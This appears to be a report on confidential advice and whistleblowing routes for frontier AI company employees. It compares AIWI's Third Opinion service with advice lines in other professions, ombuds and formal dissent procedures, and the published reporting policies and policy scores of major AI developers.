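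The evaluator might learn that a short final test is acceptable as long as the later changes were minor. She would then have to find out what her company had changed and decide whether the changes were minor. That is again a judgement about risk, which many insiders do not trust themselves to make. But it is a narrower question than the one she started with, and she could ask a colleague about it without seeming to accuse anyone.

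She could also send a follow-up asking whether a certain kind of extra training counts as minor. But questions that are harmless individually could together describe her company's model quite well, so she would have to apply the colleague test to the whole conversation with each follow-up.

AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. It says that it probably has no suitable person ready for any given question. It should be able to find one for a common problem, such as the terms of an exit agreement. But the people who best understand an unusual finding about a new model may all work for AI companies, which would rule many of them out. An insider could wait weeks and receive nothing, which wouldn't be a sign that the concern was baseless.

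A confident but mistaken answer may leave an insider worse off. The evaluator may drop a sound concern if the experts wrongly reassure her, or risk her job over a harmless schedule change if they wrongly alarm her. Asking for several experts and their names gives her some protection, because she can see whether they disagree and look up their past work.

### From expert opinions to legal help

OAISIS kept Third Opinion separate from whistleblowing when it launched the service in December 2024. Its co-founder Maximilian Nebl said in the launch announcement that the group was "focused solely" on helping AI professionals understand their situation and manage their risks. If asked, the founders were willing to discuss organisations that support whistleblowers, but this was a secondary part of their work.

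By July 2025, when the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) called on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, it had adopted its present name. In August, Koch told The Cognitive Revolution about a longer process. If the experts' answers do not settle the concern, AIWI introduces the insider to lawyers who have experience with whistleblowers and work for free. Where the law allows, it also connects the same experts with the lawyers to explain the technical side. An insider can skip the question and ask for a lawyer at the start.

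This hand-over avoids one of the service's main restrictions, because an insider can give a lawyer the confidential facts under legal privilege, and the lawyer can then ask an expert about the actual case. AIWI warns that conversations with its own staff about finding a support organisation are not privileged, and asks people to leave out the details of their concern. If the evaluator went through a lawyer, her question could again include the three days, the ten days and the broken promise.

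Koch said in the same interview that AIWI could also help with legal costs. AIWI's page on legal fees, last changed in November 2025, puts the legal costs of a typical retaliation case at $20,000 to $200,000. It lists three organisations that offer grants and free legal advice: Psst, The Signals Network and LASST. LASST's fund for AI safety whistleblowers pays only for legal expenses, while the other two organisations can also help with costs such as therapy, security or living expenses during a case. Insiders may want to check that the money is still available, because Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, a directory entry last modified in April 2026, marks the LASST fund as inactive. Either page could be out of date.

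By July 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI)'s home page, *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, began with the aim of connecting staff to attorneys and funding. Third Opinion had become the first step, followed by access to lawyers and, if necessary, help with the costs. AIWI says it emphasizes legal help because most insiders seek support far too late. It still doesn't ask insiders to commit to going further, and it hopes the experts' answers will reassure them.

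The consultation itself has changed little. An insider with a serious concern is better off than in 2024, because she no longer has to start again with a lawyer who doesn't understand the technology. The new name is less helpful to someone who only wants to know whether three days of testing is enough, because she has to write to an organisation with "whistleblower" in its title. An employer that found out would probably read more into that than into a message to OAISIS. Many people at this stage do not think of themselves as whistleblowers, so some may never look at the service.

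### No public record of use

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has not published how many people have used Third Opinion, how long they waited or whether the answers helped. No independent evaluation or first-hand account by a user is public. In July 2026, AIWI's *Research and News* listed eight publications, none about the service's results. AIWI's 22 published case studies are about whistleblowers, not people who consulted Third Opinion. Saunders praised the idea in the launch announcement, before the service had a record to judge, and Labenz has said only that he would have used it in 2022.

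People may be using the service despite the lack of accounts from them. Users are anonymous, AIWI deletes their conversations, and someone whose doubts turned out to be unfounded has good reason to keep quiet about them. Low use would not prove that the service had failed either, because, as Labenz put it to Koch, nobody ever calls in a world where everything goes well.

But AIWI could publish yearly figures without exposing anyone, including how many questions it received, how often it found an expert and how long people typically waited. The typical wait would be the most useful figure for an insider with a week left before a release. Koch's campaign asks AI companies for similar figures about their own reporting systems, such as the number of reports, response times and user satisfaction.

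## Independent advice lines in other professions

AIWI has published no count of its users, but some older advice services report theirs every year. Workers in Britain and the Netherlands can ask someone outside their employer for advice before they report anything, and so can American lawyers and soldiers. Engineers could do so for one year in the 1990s. Most of these advisers answer legal questions about what the caller may do, must do, or risks by doing. They seldom judge whether what worries the caller is dangerous, which is what an AI company employee who doubts a release decision most wants to know.

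### Protect

Protect is a British charity that gives workers free legal advice on raising concerns about their workplace. It registered as a charity in August 1993. Open Charities' *Protect (Whistleblowing Advice) Limited* still lists its former name, Public Concern at Work.

Callers speak to a legally qualified or experienced adviser supervised by a solicitor, according to New Law Journal's *Protecting whistleblowers as employers ignore concerns* (2025). The adviser explains the law and helps them work out how best to raise the concern. Protect's *Impact report 2024* (2025) describes the advice as "completely confidential", and British law separately protects what workers tell a legal adviser to get advice. A caller can therefore name the employer and describe what happened, but an insider who writes to AIWI must leave both out.

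Demand for Protect's advice keeps growing. It worked on 3,047 cases in 2023, according to the Law Gazette, and counted 3,336 in 2024. Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) reports 3,589 new cases and 19,645 calls and emails for 2025, or about 5.5 contacts per new case.

Many of these callers had already raised their concerns. In 2025, 71 percent told Protect that their employer had then victimised, suspended or dismissed them, or forced them to resign, and 38 percent said their employer had ignored the concern. These figures cannot be generalised to all whistleblowers, because people whose employer thanked them and fixed the problem have little reason to call.

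Protect advised a shop worker it calls Georgia, who had reported her manager for overcharging a customer and keeping the difference. Her employer made her repeat the allegation in front of him and dismissed her the next day. She contacted Protect only when the deadline for a tribunal claim was close. The adviser told her that she could also bring claims against the manager who dismissed her and the HR officer who had exposed her, and she negotiated a five-figure settlement. The advice helped, but it came too late to inform her decision to report the manager, which is when outside advice should be available.

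Among callers who gave feedback, 96 percent would recommend the line, 89 percent said they understood their rights and options better, and 84 percent found the advice helpful or very helpful. Protect cautions that few people responded, and it doesn't give the number. Even feedback from many callers would measure only satisfaction, and a caller can be very pleased with wrong advice.

Protect earns most of its income by training and advising employers, and raises the rest from grants and donations. In 2025 it ran 47 training sessions for almost 800 people. It has clients in every sector, so it can probably afford to lose one whose staff call the advice line. A similar charity for AI would have only a handful of large companies to sell to.

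### The Dutch House for Whistleblowers

The Dutch House for Whistleblowers (Huis voor Klokkenluiders) is a public body that advises people who suspect wrongdoing at work and can also investigate it. The state funds it, but the interior minister cannot set its policy or ask about its cases. It spent just under €6 million in 2025 and had about 35 full-time-equivalent staff, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026).

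Much of the criticism of the original Dutch whistleblowing bill concerned its plan to put advice and investigation in one body, as the law firm De Brauw noted in *Opposition to Dutch bill on whistleblowers*. An adviser supports the caller, while an investigator must also be fair to the employer, and callers may hold back if they think the two will talk. There is also a case for combining the two roles. Kim Loyens and Wim Vandekerckhove compared whistleblowing institutions in several countries and found that people may not reach the right authority when the work is spread over many, according to a summary by Utrecht University (2018).

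Dutch law lets one body both advise whistleblowers and investigate their cases, but keeps the two functions separate. The *Whistleblower Protection Act* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2023, in English) assigns each board member to either the advice department or the investigation department, and bars anyone who has advised on a case from helping to investigate it. Advisers may not pass on what the caller told them, or what they advised, unless the caller agrees in writing. Board members must also stay out of any case that involves a relative or an organisation they have worked for. Provisions published by the Huis voor Klokkenluiders (2024) also protect the advice records from freedom-of-information requests. An AI organisation that wanted both to answer questions and to collect reports could copy these rules almost word for word.

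The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority (the House) can help before anyone has broken a law, since the Act also covers serious risks to public health or safety. It advises contractors and subcontractors as well as employees. It requires reasonable grounds for a concern, so someone with only a vague unease might not qualify. The hypothetical evaluator would probably qualify if she worked in the Netherlands.

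Callers can stay anonymous at first, and 17 percent of those who phone do, but they must give their name to get further help. The adviser explains their options and may refer them to a regulator, a free lawyer or psychological support. The House sometimes also contacts the employer. In one case, a school did nothing about an employee's report of fire-safety breaches in a chemistry classroom until the House got in touch.

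New requests for advice from the Huis voor Klokkenluiders rose from 369 in 2023 to 467 in 2024 and 697 in 2025, and its staff could not keep up. It aims to contact people within five days, but the wait had reached six weeks by the end of the summer of 2025 and still averaged three weeks at the end of the year, as long as Tom waited for his answers in AIWI's example. A public budget and a permanent staff therefore do not guarantee help in the week before a release.

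Most requests never became whistleblowing cases. Of the 686 that the House closed in 2025, 28 percent came from people with no working relationship to the organisation and 15 percent were individual employment disputes. In another 18 percent the advisers could no longer reach the person. The House handled 90 cases that it regarded as suspected wrongdoing in the legal sense, and closed 41 of them. Its percentages work out as follows:

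| Why the House closed the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| The problem was wholly or partly solved | 15 |
| The House could give no further advice | 15 |
| The caller broke off contact without a reason | 9 |
| The caller stopped because of the strain | 2 |

These outcomes are more informative than satisfaction scores, although they don't show how often the advice solved the problem. The House's chairman wrote to parliament that nine in ten whistleblowers experience some form of retaliation. This figure, the House's best known, comes from the closed cases. Callers described such treatment in 88 percent of them, which amounts to about 36 people, all of whom had sought help.

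Asking the House for advice is formally not a report, but some Dutch judges have treated the date an employee contacted the House as the date of the report. This may help an employee who later claims retaliation. However, the whole design depends on the distinction between asking for advice and reporting, and these rulings make that distinction less clear.

The House now wants the power to punish employers who retaliate. The minister has put this on hold. He argued that such powers would harm the House's advice and investigation work, according to a parliamentary paper in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications.

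### Ethics lines for American lawyers

A lawyer who needs advice about their own conduct often can't explain the problem without revealing a client's secrets. Many American bar associations, the professional bodies for lawyers, run ethics lines for such questions. The bar typically pays for the line, and its staff or volunteers help callers apply the profession's written rules to something they are about to do. These advisers don't investigate the client, and their answers usually don't bind the authorities who discipline lawyers.

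The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states largely follow, make an exception to lawyers' duty of confidentiality. A lawyer may reveal client information as far as reasonably necessary "to secure legal advice about the lawyer's compliance with these Rules". American Inns of Court's *Seeking Advice about Compliance with Ethics Rules* reproduces the text. Kansas Courts' *Rule 240 1.6* contains the same exception, and the D.C. Bar's wider version covers advice about the lawyer's compliance with the law in general.

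The exception is narrow, which makes it easier for clients to accept. Lawyers may reveal only what they need to in order to get legal advice about their own duties, so telling a friend or a journalist would still be a breach. A lawyer who suspects that a client is hiding a dangerous defect can ask whether they have to stop acting for the client, and give the facts on which the answer depends. The exception would not cover a general conversation about whether the client is a good company.

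A similar clause in an AI company's contracts would let the evaluator consult an approved adviser without leaving out confidential details. Suppose she has to sign a statement that the team has tested the final version properly. She could tell the adviser that a test planned for ten days lasted three and ask whether she can honestly sign.

But the legal profession writes its own rules and can discipline members who abuse them. AI engineers have no licensing body, so each company would have to grant the exception itself, or a legislature would have to impose it. It is also hard to say how well the bar lines work, because there seems to be no national count of the calls or study of whether the advice was right.

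### The Orders Project

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones, and they may have very little time to tell them apart. A group of retired military lawyers formed the Orders Project to advise them for free, according to Federal News Network's *New project provides free counsel for service members*. The project belongs to the National Institute of Military Justice and dates from 2020, according to the Military Law Task Force, a peer organisation.

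The founders of the Orders Project described their service as "second opinions". Eugene Fidell, one of the lawyers behind the project, told Military Times that they were not trying to pre-empt the chain of command (*Inside the Orders Project giving second opinions on orders to election-wary troops*, 2020). He said troops with a question should first call the military's own lawyers, and the project would be available if those lawyers were uncomfortable taking the call, though he hoped nobody would need it.

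Five years later, calls to the project were rising, and some came from staff officers involved in planning strikes on boats that the US government suspected of carrying drugs, as PBS reported in *Military personnel seek legal advice on whether Trump-ordered missions are lawful*. Rosenblatt, who speaks for the project, told Michigan Public (2025) that superiors put heavy pressure on some career officers who declined to approve plans. These officers called to ask how they could do the right thing without needlessly wrecking their careers.

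He said the lawyers advise on what is best for the caller, such as how to document the pressure and what questions to ask, and do not issue "grand decrees" on whether an order is lawful. This restraint makes sense because an outside lawyer may be missing the most important document. PBS cited a report that Justice Department lawyers had written a classified memo arguing that troops involved in the strikes would not be in legal jeopardy. A caller could not lawfully read that memo to the lawyer over the phone. Labenz's friends were limited in the same way in 2022.

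The Orders Project's *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders* (2025) is cautious. It advises service members to get a clear statement of the order, preferably in writing, and to seek advice straight away, if they can, from inside the military, where it lists the chain of command, military lawyers, the inspector general and chaplains. Unless the order is clearly illegal, it advises them to avoid saying that they refuse and not to delay complying while they wait for clarification.

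Some military lawyers still wish the project did not exist. *Why the “Orders Project” is troubling* (2020), a commentary on a Duke University website, warned that service members might misunderstand it. The worry has some force, because a soldier who took a second opinion as permission to disobey could face a court martial, while the adviser would face no penalty. An AI employee who took an expert's alarm as permission to break a confidentiality agreement would likewise bear the risk alone. Public accounts of the project mention a rise in calls but give no totals or outcomes, so it is not known how often callers make that mistake.

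### The IEEE ethics hotline

The IEEE, the world's largest professional society for engineers, came closest to offering a technical second opinion. Its ethics hotline opened in August 1996 and closed a year later. Stephen Unger, a Columbia University computer scientist who chaired the committee in charge, wrote an angry, detailed essay about it.

Engineers mostly contacted the IEEE hotline by email. IEEE staff handled routine questions and passed the rest to volunteers on the committee, who usually replied within a few days. The hotline was meant to let an engineer talk a problem through with an experienced, sympathetic colleague. The volunteers did not give legal advice, tell anyone what to do or speak for the IEEE. One or two people a week used the hotline, although Unger thought very few members had heard of it.

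Some of the people who sought advice had serious problems. One engineer had found that a misplaced valve in an infant respirator could expose babies to dangerously high lung pressure. Another said that managers had told him to falsify test results on computer chips to defraud a supplier. A software engineer at a hospital reported that a team planned to cut back on testing an intensive-care monitoring system because its interface was so late.

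The hospital case closely resembles the hypothetical evaluator's, but it was easier to judge from outside because engineers already knew a good deal about how such software fails and what an untested fault could do to a patient. Even without access to the hospital's records, a volunteer could see that the plan was alarming.

In two cases the volunteers suggested applying to another IEEE committee for formal support, and the IEEE granted it for the first time since 1978. The volunteers told some other callers that their treatment seemed bad but would be hard to prove, and that they would probably do better to look for another job. Unger acknowledged in *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases* that the committee had not investigated most cases carefully and did not know how they ended.

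The IEEE closed the hotline, citing fear of lawsuits. In July 1997 its insurance committee called the hotline too risky, and in August its executive committee shut it down without hearing from the people who ran it. Unger had asked other organisations about their experience. The American accountants' institute took more than 7,000 ethics calls a year and had never been sued over them. The national bodies for university professors and civil liberties gave similar answers about their own advice work.

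A task force appointed by the executive committee then obtained insurance quotes, including one for $1 million of cover at about $5,000 a year, and recommended reopening the hotline. The treasurer replied that the policies were unsatisfactory but did not explain why. In February 1998, the committee rejected the recommendation after a closed session with the IEEE's lawyer. The president had excluded Unger from that session.

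This account comes from someone who had lost his project, and we don't have the lawyer's side. The hotline's year without a lawsuit is also weak evidence, because it had handled perhaps a hundred questions. The accountants' record is stronger evidence, but an accountant who asks how to apply a professional rule is less likely to provoke a lawsuit than an engineer who says that a named product could kill infants. Still, an insurer that expected lawsuits would be unlikely to offer cover so cheaply.

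Liability may not have been the only reason. Wally Read, the IEEE's president in 1996, believed that the organization should stay out of ethical disputes between employers and employees, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*. In 2005 the board adopted a policy that stopped its ethics committee from supporting members in such disputes. ETHW's *Oral-History:Professionalism and Ethics Interview of Walter Elden* credits Elden, who campaigned against that policy for years, with getting advice and support restored in 2022. The IEEE's current confidential line takes reports of misconduct and asks people to come back after seven to ten business days for any follow-up questions, so it would not suit an engineer who only wanted to talk something through.

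### Reporting without advice: NASA's system

Aviation collects uncertain concerns in bulk through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work on 15 April 1976, after the crash of TWA Flight 514. According to the system's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, the Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system and gives people incentives to report, but NASA runs it. The regulator chose NASA because it was separate from the bodies that investigate and punish.

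Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report incidents and hazards to NASA, however minor they seem. NASA removes the names of people and companies, analyses the reports and warns the industry about the problems it finds. Reporters are protected from having their reports used against them in enforcement. NASA received more than 106,000 reports in 2023 and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

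A pilot who isn't sure whether a near miss matters has little need for a third party's opinion, because reporting it takes little effort, carries little risk, and leaves the judgment to NASA's analysts. But the analysts don't tell pilots whether they were right to worry or what to do about the next day's flight, because the reporting system exists to improve aviation as a whole.

AI companies could use a similar system for small recurring faults, such as monitoring that fails for a few days after a launch. It would help the evaluator less. NASA can hide one crew among a great many flights, but so few companies develop frontier models that removing names might not hide which one she works for. She would also need an answer before anyone could find a pattern in the reports.

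### What an AI advice line could borrow

The older services can answer quickly, when they have the staff, because the adviser has something to check the question against.

| Service | What a caller might ask | What the adviser can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | How do I raise this, and what if my employer retaliates? | Employment law |
| House for Whistleblowers | Does this count as wrongdoing, and who deals with it? | The Dutch Act |
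| Bar ethics lines | May I do this for my client? | Written professional rules |
| Orders Project | What are my options if this order is unlawful? | Military law |
| IEEE hotline | My employer is cutting corners on safety. What can I do? | A code of ethics and engineering experience |

An adviser to AI staff could check the legal questions in the same way. The technical questions have no such standard to check against, and the AI field has much less shared experience than the IEEE's volunteers could draw on. A technical opinion on a new model will therefore take longer and be less certain than any advice these services offer, whoever runs the line.

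The Orders Project's approach is the easiest to copy because the adviser doesn't have to settle the main question. An adviser who knew nothing about the model could help the evaluator ask in writing what had changed and who had approved the shorter test, and could explain which records she may lawfully keep. All of this could be done within her week, and the answers might resolve her doubt without an outside expert.

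For the technical question, permission to share the facts is the most useful feature to borrow. Dutch employers with at least 50 staff must state in their reporting procedures that employees may consult an adviser confidentially. An AI company could say the same in its own policy, but it would also have to say how much technical detail employees may share, and with whom. A sensible limit, taken from the bar rule, is that employees may share only what is necessary to get advice about their own duties. Companies might agree more readily if they could approve a list of advisers in advance, though employees would then wonder how the company had chosen them.

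A line that served only AI companies would probably also get very few cases. Britain has about 34 million people in work, and Protect took on 3,589 cases in 2025, or roughly one for every 9,500 workers. At that rate, the few thousand insiders Koch has in mind would produce one case every two or three years. They are surely more worried than the average British worker, but even at a hundred times the rate they would produce only a few dozen cases a year. Such low numbers would make it hard to keep skilled advisers available at short notice, or to publish detailed outcomes without exposing someone.

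This is a good reason to add technical experts to an established legal advice line instead of building a separate one. The host would have other work to keep its staff busy, and calling it would not identify someone as a worried AI employee. The host would need to agree on insurance before the first call, since the IEEE's leaders closed their hotline over a risk that insurers had been willing to cover.

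## Ombuds offices, dissent procedures and AI companies' own channels

An outside adviser has to rely on what the insider is allowed to tell them. People inside the company can look up the rest, and some of them can postpone a release. Other large organisations let staff raise concerns with such people, either off the record through an ombuds or on the record through a formal dissent that somebody has to answer. AI companies mostly offer a reporting channel instead. Using it commits the insider more than talking to an ombuds would, and it comes with fewer guarantees than a formal dissent.

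### What an ombuds can do

The International Ombuds Association, the profession's main body, sets four standards for ombuds who work inside organisations:

- **Independence:** the ombuds sits outside the management line and holds no other post that could compromise the role.
- **Impartiality:** the ombuds takes no side, and so is neither the employee's advocate nor the company's.
- **Informality:** the ombuds does not conduct formal investigations, decide cases or make policy, and nobody has to use the office.
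- **Confidentiality:** the ombuds does not reveal who came or what they said without permission, unless there seems to be an imminent risk of serious harm.

The ombuds decides whether a risk is serious and imminent enough to break a confidence. In an ordinary workplace, such a risk is usually a threat of violence, which most people can recognise. An ombuds who hears that a company is about to release a dangerous model would have to make a technical judgement that they are probably not equipped to make. An insider should ask how the ombuds interprets this exception to confidentiality before giving any details.

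Telling an ombuds also does not put the company on formal notice. When an employee reports a problem to a manager, the law often treats the company as knowing about it, and the company may then have a duty to act. An ombuds office's charter normally states that the ombuds has no authority to receive such notice, so telling the ombuds does not oblige the company to investigate. Without this rule, the ombuds could hardly promise confidentiality, because any conversation might oblige them to tell someone.

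An employee who claims that the company punished her for raising a concern usually has to show that the company knew about it, and a talk with the ombuds won't show that. If she wants a record, she also has to report the concern through another channel. A court may or may not respect the ombuds's promise of confidentiality.

With permission, an ombuds can raise a question with someone else without naming the person who asked it. An ombuds can also tell executives about patterns in complaints. If people from three teams complained about rushed testing, the ombuds could report that testing schedules were causing concern without saying who had complained. The hypothetical evaluator knows that the final version of a model got three days of testing instead of ten. Reporting patterns would help her less if she were the only one to come forward.

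An AI company employee may not have an ombuds to talk to. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked them who may receive staff concerns and published their answers in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The options included an ombudsperson, but no company chose it.

### Formal dissent in three US agencies

In a formal dissent procedure, an employee writes down her disagreement, normally under her own name, and the organisation has to reply. Three US government bodies have well-known procedures of this kind, which worked roughly as follows in the early 2020s.

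| Procedure | Who answers | By when | Does the decision wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission: non-concurrence | The managers responsible for the document | Before the agency issues the document | Yes, for an answer |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission: differing professional opinion | A senior official, after a panel has reviewed the case | Usually several months | No |
| NASA: dissenting opinion | The next level of management and technical authority | No fixed number of days | Preferably, but a manager can go ahead at risk |
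| State Department: Dissent Channel | The Secretary of State's policy planning staff | Normally 30 to 60 working days | No |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. An employee who disagrees with a draft document, such as a licence approval, can refuse to concur and write down why. The managers responsible for the document must reply in writing. They can change the document or issue it despite the objection, but the objection stays with the document as it moves up for approval.

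A differing professional opinion challenges a position the agency has already taken. The employee submits a written case, and a senior official appoints a panel of people who did not work on the matter. The employee can suggest candidates for one of the panel seats. The panel reports to the official, who decides, and the employee can appeal to the top of the agency.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence, and that it should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand the shaking. The agency rejected his case in 2014 and dismissed his appeal that September, more than a year after he had filed. The reactors kept running while the agency considered his case. In surveys, some agency staff have also said that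 they doubt the procedures work or fear that using them would harm their careers, and in 2018 the agency produced a study of reprisals against staff with differing views.

NASA developed its dissent process after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts. Investigators found that engineers had wanted images of the shuttle's damaged wing while it was in orbit, but managers had not obtained them. Under the rules, the two sides in a dispute first write down the facts they agree on, then their positions and reasons. The dispute goes to the next level of management and to a separate line of technical authorities, who do not answer to the project. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA. A project manager may go ahead before the dispute is settled, but must inform the level above.

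In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two men put their objections on record but did not try to block the flight. Griffin therefore made the decision knowing who disagreed and why, which Columbia's managers had not done. Discovery flew safely in July, but that does not prove Griffin was right, since a launch with a one in a hundred chance of disaster would usually go well too.

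The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Staff can use it to send policy disagreements to the Secretary's office, and their superiors can't block them. The policy planning staff acknowledges each message within two working days and then drafts a full reply. In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse and to urge the department to speed up evacuations. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read and answered the message. Kabul fell about a month after they sent it, before the channel's normal deadline for a full reply.

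The department's rules forbid reprisals, but politicians can still make dissenters feel unwelcome. In January 2017, as diplomats were preparing a message against President Trump's travel ban, his press secretary said that they should "either get with the program or they can go". About a thousand people signed the message.

These cases became famous because management overruled the dissenters or because the dissenters turned out to be right. A dissent that changes a draft rarely makes the news, so the cases can't show how often dissent succeeds.

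Non-concurrence would suit the hypothetical evaluator best, because the decision has to wait for an answer. If her company needed her signature on the final test report and she refused to sign, it could not release the model until the manager in charge of the launch had explained in writing why three days was enough. NASA's joint statement of facts would also help her, because the manager could not complete it without telling her how much the model had changed since the last full round of tests. She doesn't know this, and no outside expert could tell her.

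Under such a procedure, the release would wait only for a written answer, not for the objector to agree, so staff could not easily use it to stall every launch. A manager who had thought about the shorter test could probably write the answer in a day. Anonymity is a harder problem, because the evaluator would have to sign her objection and everyone involved in the launch would see it.

### OpenAI's policy

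Under OpenAI's three-page *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, staff could go to their manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous Integrity Line. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that critics objected to the role of the legal team, which also has to defend the company against complaints.

OpenAI replaced it in January 2026 with the thirteen-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. The compliance team now runs the Integrity Line and coordinates the reviews. OpenAI says it can't access metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and it can exchange messages with the reporter through the line.

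OpenAI handles misconduct reports differently from AI safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator to collect documents and interview people, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. It may also inform the board's audit committee.

OpenAI reviews safety concerns but does not consider the review a formal investigation. The compliance team and experts on the subject try to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they conclude that this is the case, they may take no further action. Otherwise they can refer the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The person who raised the concern has no stated right to go to that committee directly.

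AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the new deadlines among the main improvements. But OpenAI sets these deadlines only in its procedure for misconduct. It sets no deadline for reviewing safety concerns and states only a general aim to consider them in a timely way.

The difference would affect the evaluator if she worked at OpenAI. The company lists gaps in launch processes as an example of a safety concern, and intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. She doesn't know whether anyone broke a policy on purpose. If the compliance team treated her report as a safety concern, she would have no promised date for a reply. If the team treated it as a misconduct report, she should hear back within two business days, but the 30-day update could still come three weeks after the release.

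She might also start the process without meaning to. OpenAI encourages people to report even when they aren't sure something counts as misconduct, and it expects managers to escalate issues promptly, so a tentative question to her manager could become a report. Prompt escalation helps catch problems early, but it means a manager can't offer the off-the-record conversation that an ombuds can.

Under the policy, staff may go to a government agency without telling OpenAI, but the company lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct and does not mention consulting an independent expert. In an accompanying statement, OpenAI (2026) said that raising a concern differs from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still prohibit unless the law protects the disclosure. Employees could probably still ask a general question of the kind that AIWI accepts, but they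 would have to work that out for themselves.

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. It judged that the new version addressed eight of them at least partly, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the review arrived, so the changes can't all be credited to AIWI. AIWI still found no way to appeal, no clear evidence that the compliance team is independent of executives, and no wording that would let an employee enforce the promise of non-retaliation in court. OpenAI's promise to ask for consent before sharing the identity of someone who reports a concern appears only in an appendix for the European Union.

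### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic tests and protects its most capable models. Separate, unpublished policies cover lawbreaking and other misconduct, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The published policy is for employees and board members. Research partners and outside evaluators also seem to be able to use the channel, though AIWI was still trying to find out exactly who qualifies.

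Anthropic staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, a company that supplies whistleblowing systems. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI wrote its review, or to the president if they are about that officer. Reports quickly reach someone who understands the subject and has influence. But the officer responsible for the safety policy also receives complaints that the company has broken it, and may have approved the decision in question. The president is an executive too, so neither route leads directly to the board.

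If the evaluator worked at Anthropic, she would first have to find out where the company had promised ten days of testing. This channel would cover her concern if the promise was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, but might not if it was made informally to the testing team. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two other routes: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. She could use the forum to ask about the test schedule, but her colleagues might then learn of her doubt.

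Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has committed to checking whether it follows its own reporting policy, through continuous monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI called it the first leading AI company to make such a commitment publicly. Anthropic did not specify what it would measure or whether it would publish the results.

### The other companies

The other leading developers publish less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence collected until 3 June 2026, found no complete public policy at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral or any of the three Chinese companies it examined.

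Google has a public code of conduct that forbids retaliation and covers contractors as well as employees. It told the institute in the 2025 survey that staff can take a report to a board member, and that the people handling reports include AI experts and can hire outside experts without asking management. Google also said that it acknowledges reports within seven days and finishes with them within 90, and that if it misses a deadline, the person can take the concern to a regulator or another outside party. As described, this process is better than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has published. But outsiders can't check Google's survey answers, and employees can't easily hold the company to them.

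Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that isn't public. Meta told the institute that it was developing a separate procedure for AI risks, which would let staff report anonymously. All reports would eventually reach its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, among others. These people could act on a testing problem, but staff might hesitate to complain to those who run the work.

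xAI has said that its staff can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. In the 2025 survey it allowed anonymous reports but named no technical measures to protect the reporter, and it had no deadlines for replying. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, and Alibaba has a code of ethics that directs staff to a compliance officer. The institute found nothing public from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

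### Scoring the policies

The institute scores each company's policy from 0 to 10. It rates 29 items in five equally weighted groups, such as reporting channels and the handling of investigations. Its researchers use public documents and the companies' survey answers, and give zero where they have no information.

| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
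| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The large gap between the top four and the rest probably reflects a real difference in what the companies have disclosed, but the order of the top three means very little. In July 2026 the institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI describes this in its policy and had scored 10 for it in November. Correcting this score would raise OpenAI's average to 5.6 and almost erase Anthropic's lead.

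Other scores changed for reasons that may be unrelated to the companies' behaviour. Anthropic scored 10 in November and zero in July for protecting staff who responsibly go to the media. At the time of the November score, Anthropic had not yet published its policy, but it had said in the survey that it broadly protected staff who went to outsiders after internal channels failed. In July the Future of Life Institute listed the published policy as its source, so Anthropic may have lost the points by replacing a broad assurance with a specific document.

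The institute's label "ombudsperson channel" could mislead an insider. The institute defines it as a reporting channel run by an outside contractor, and gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta full marks for it. Someone who uses such a channel makes a report to the company rather than having the informal, off-the-record conversation that the ombuds profession's standards describe.

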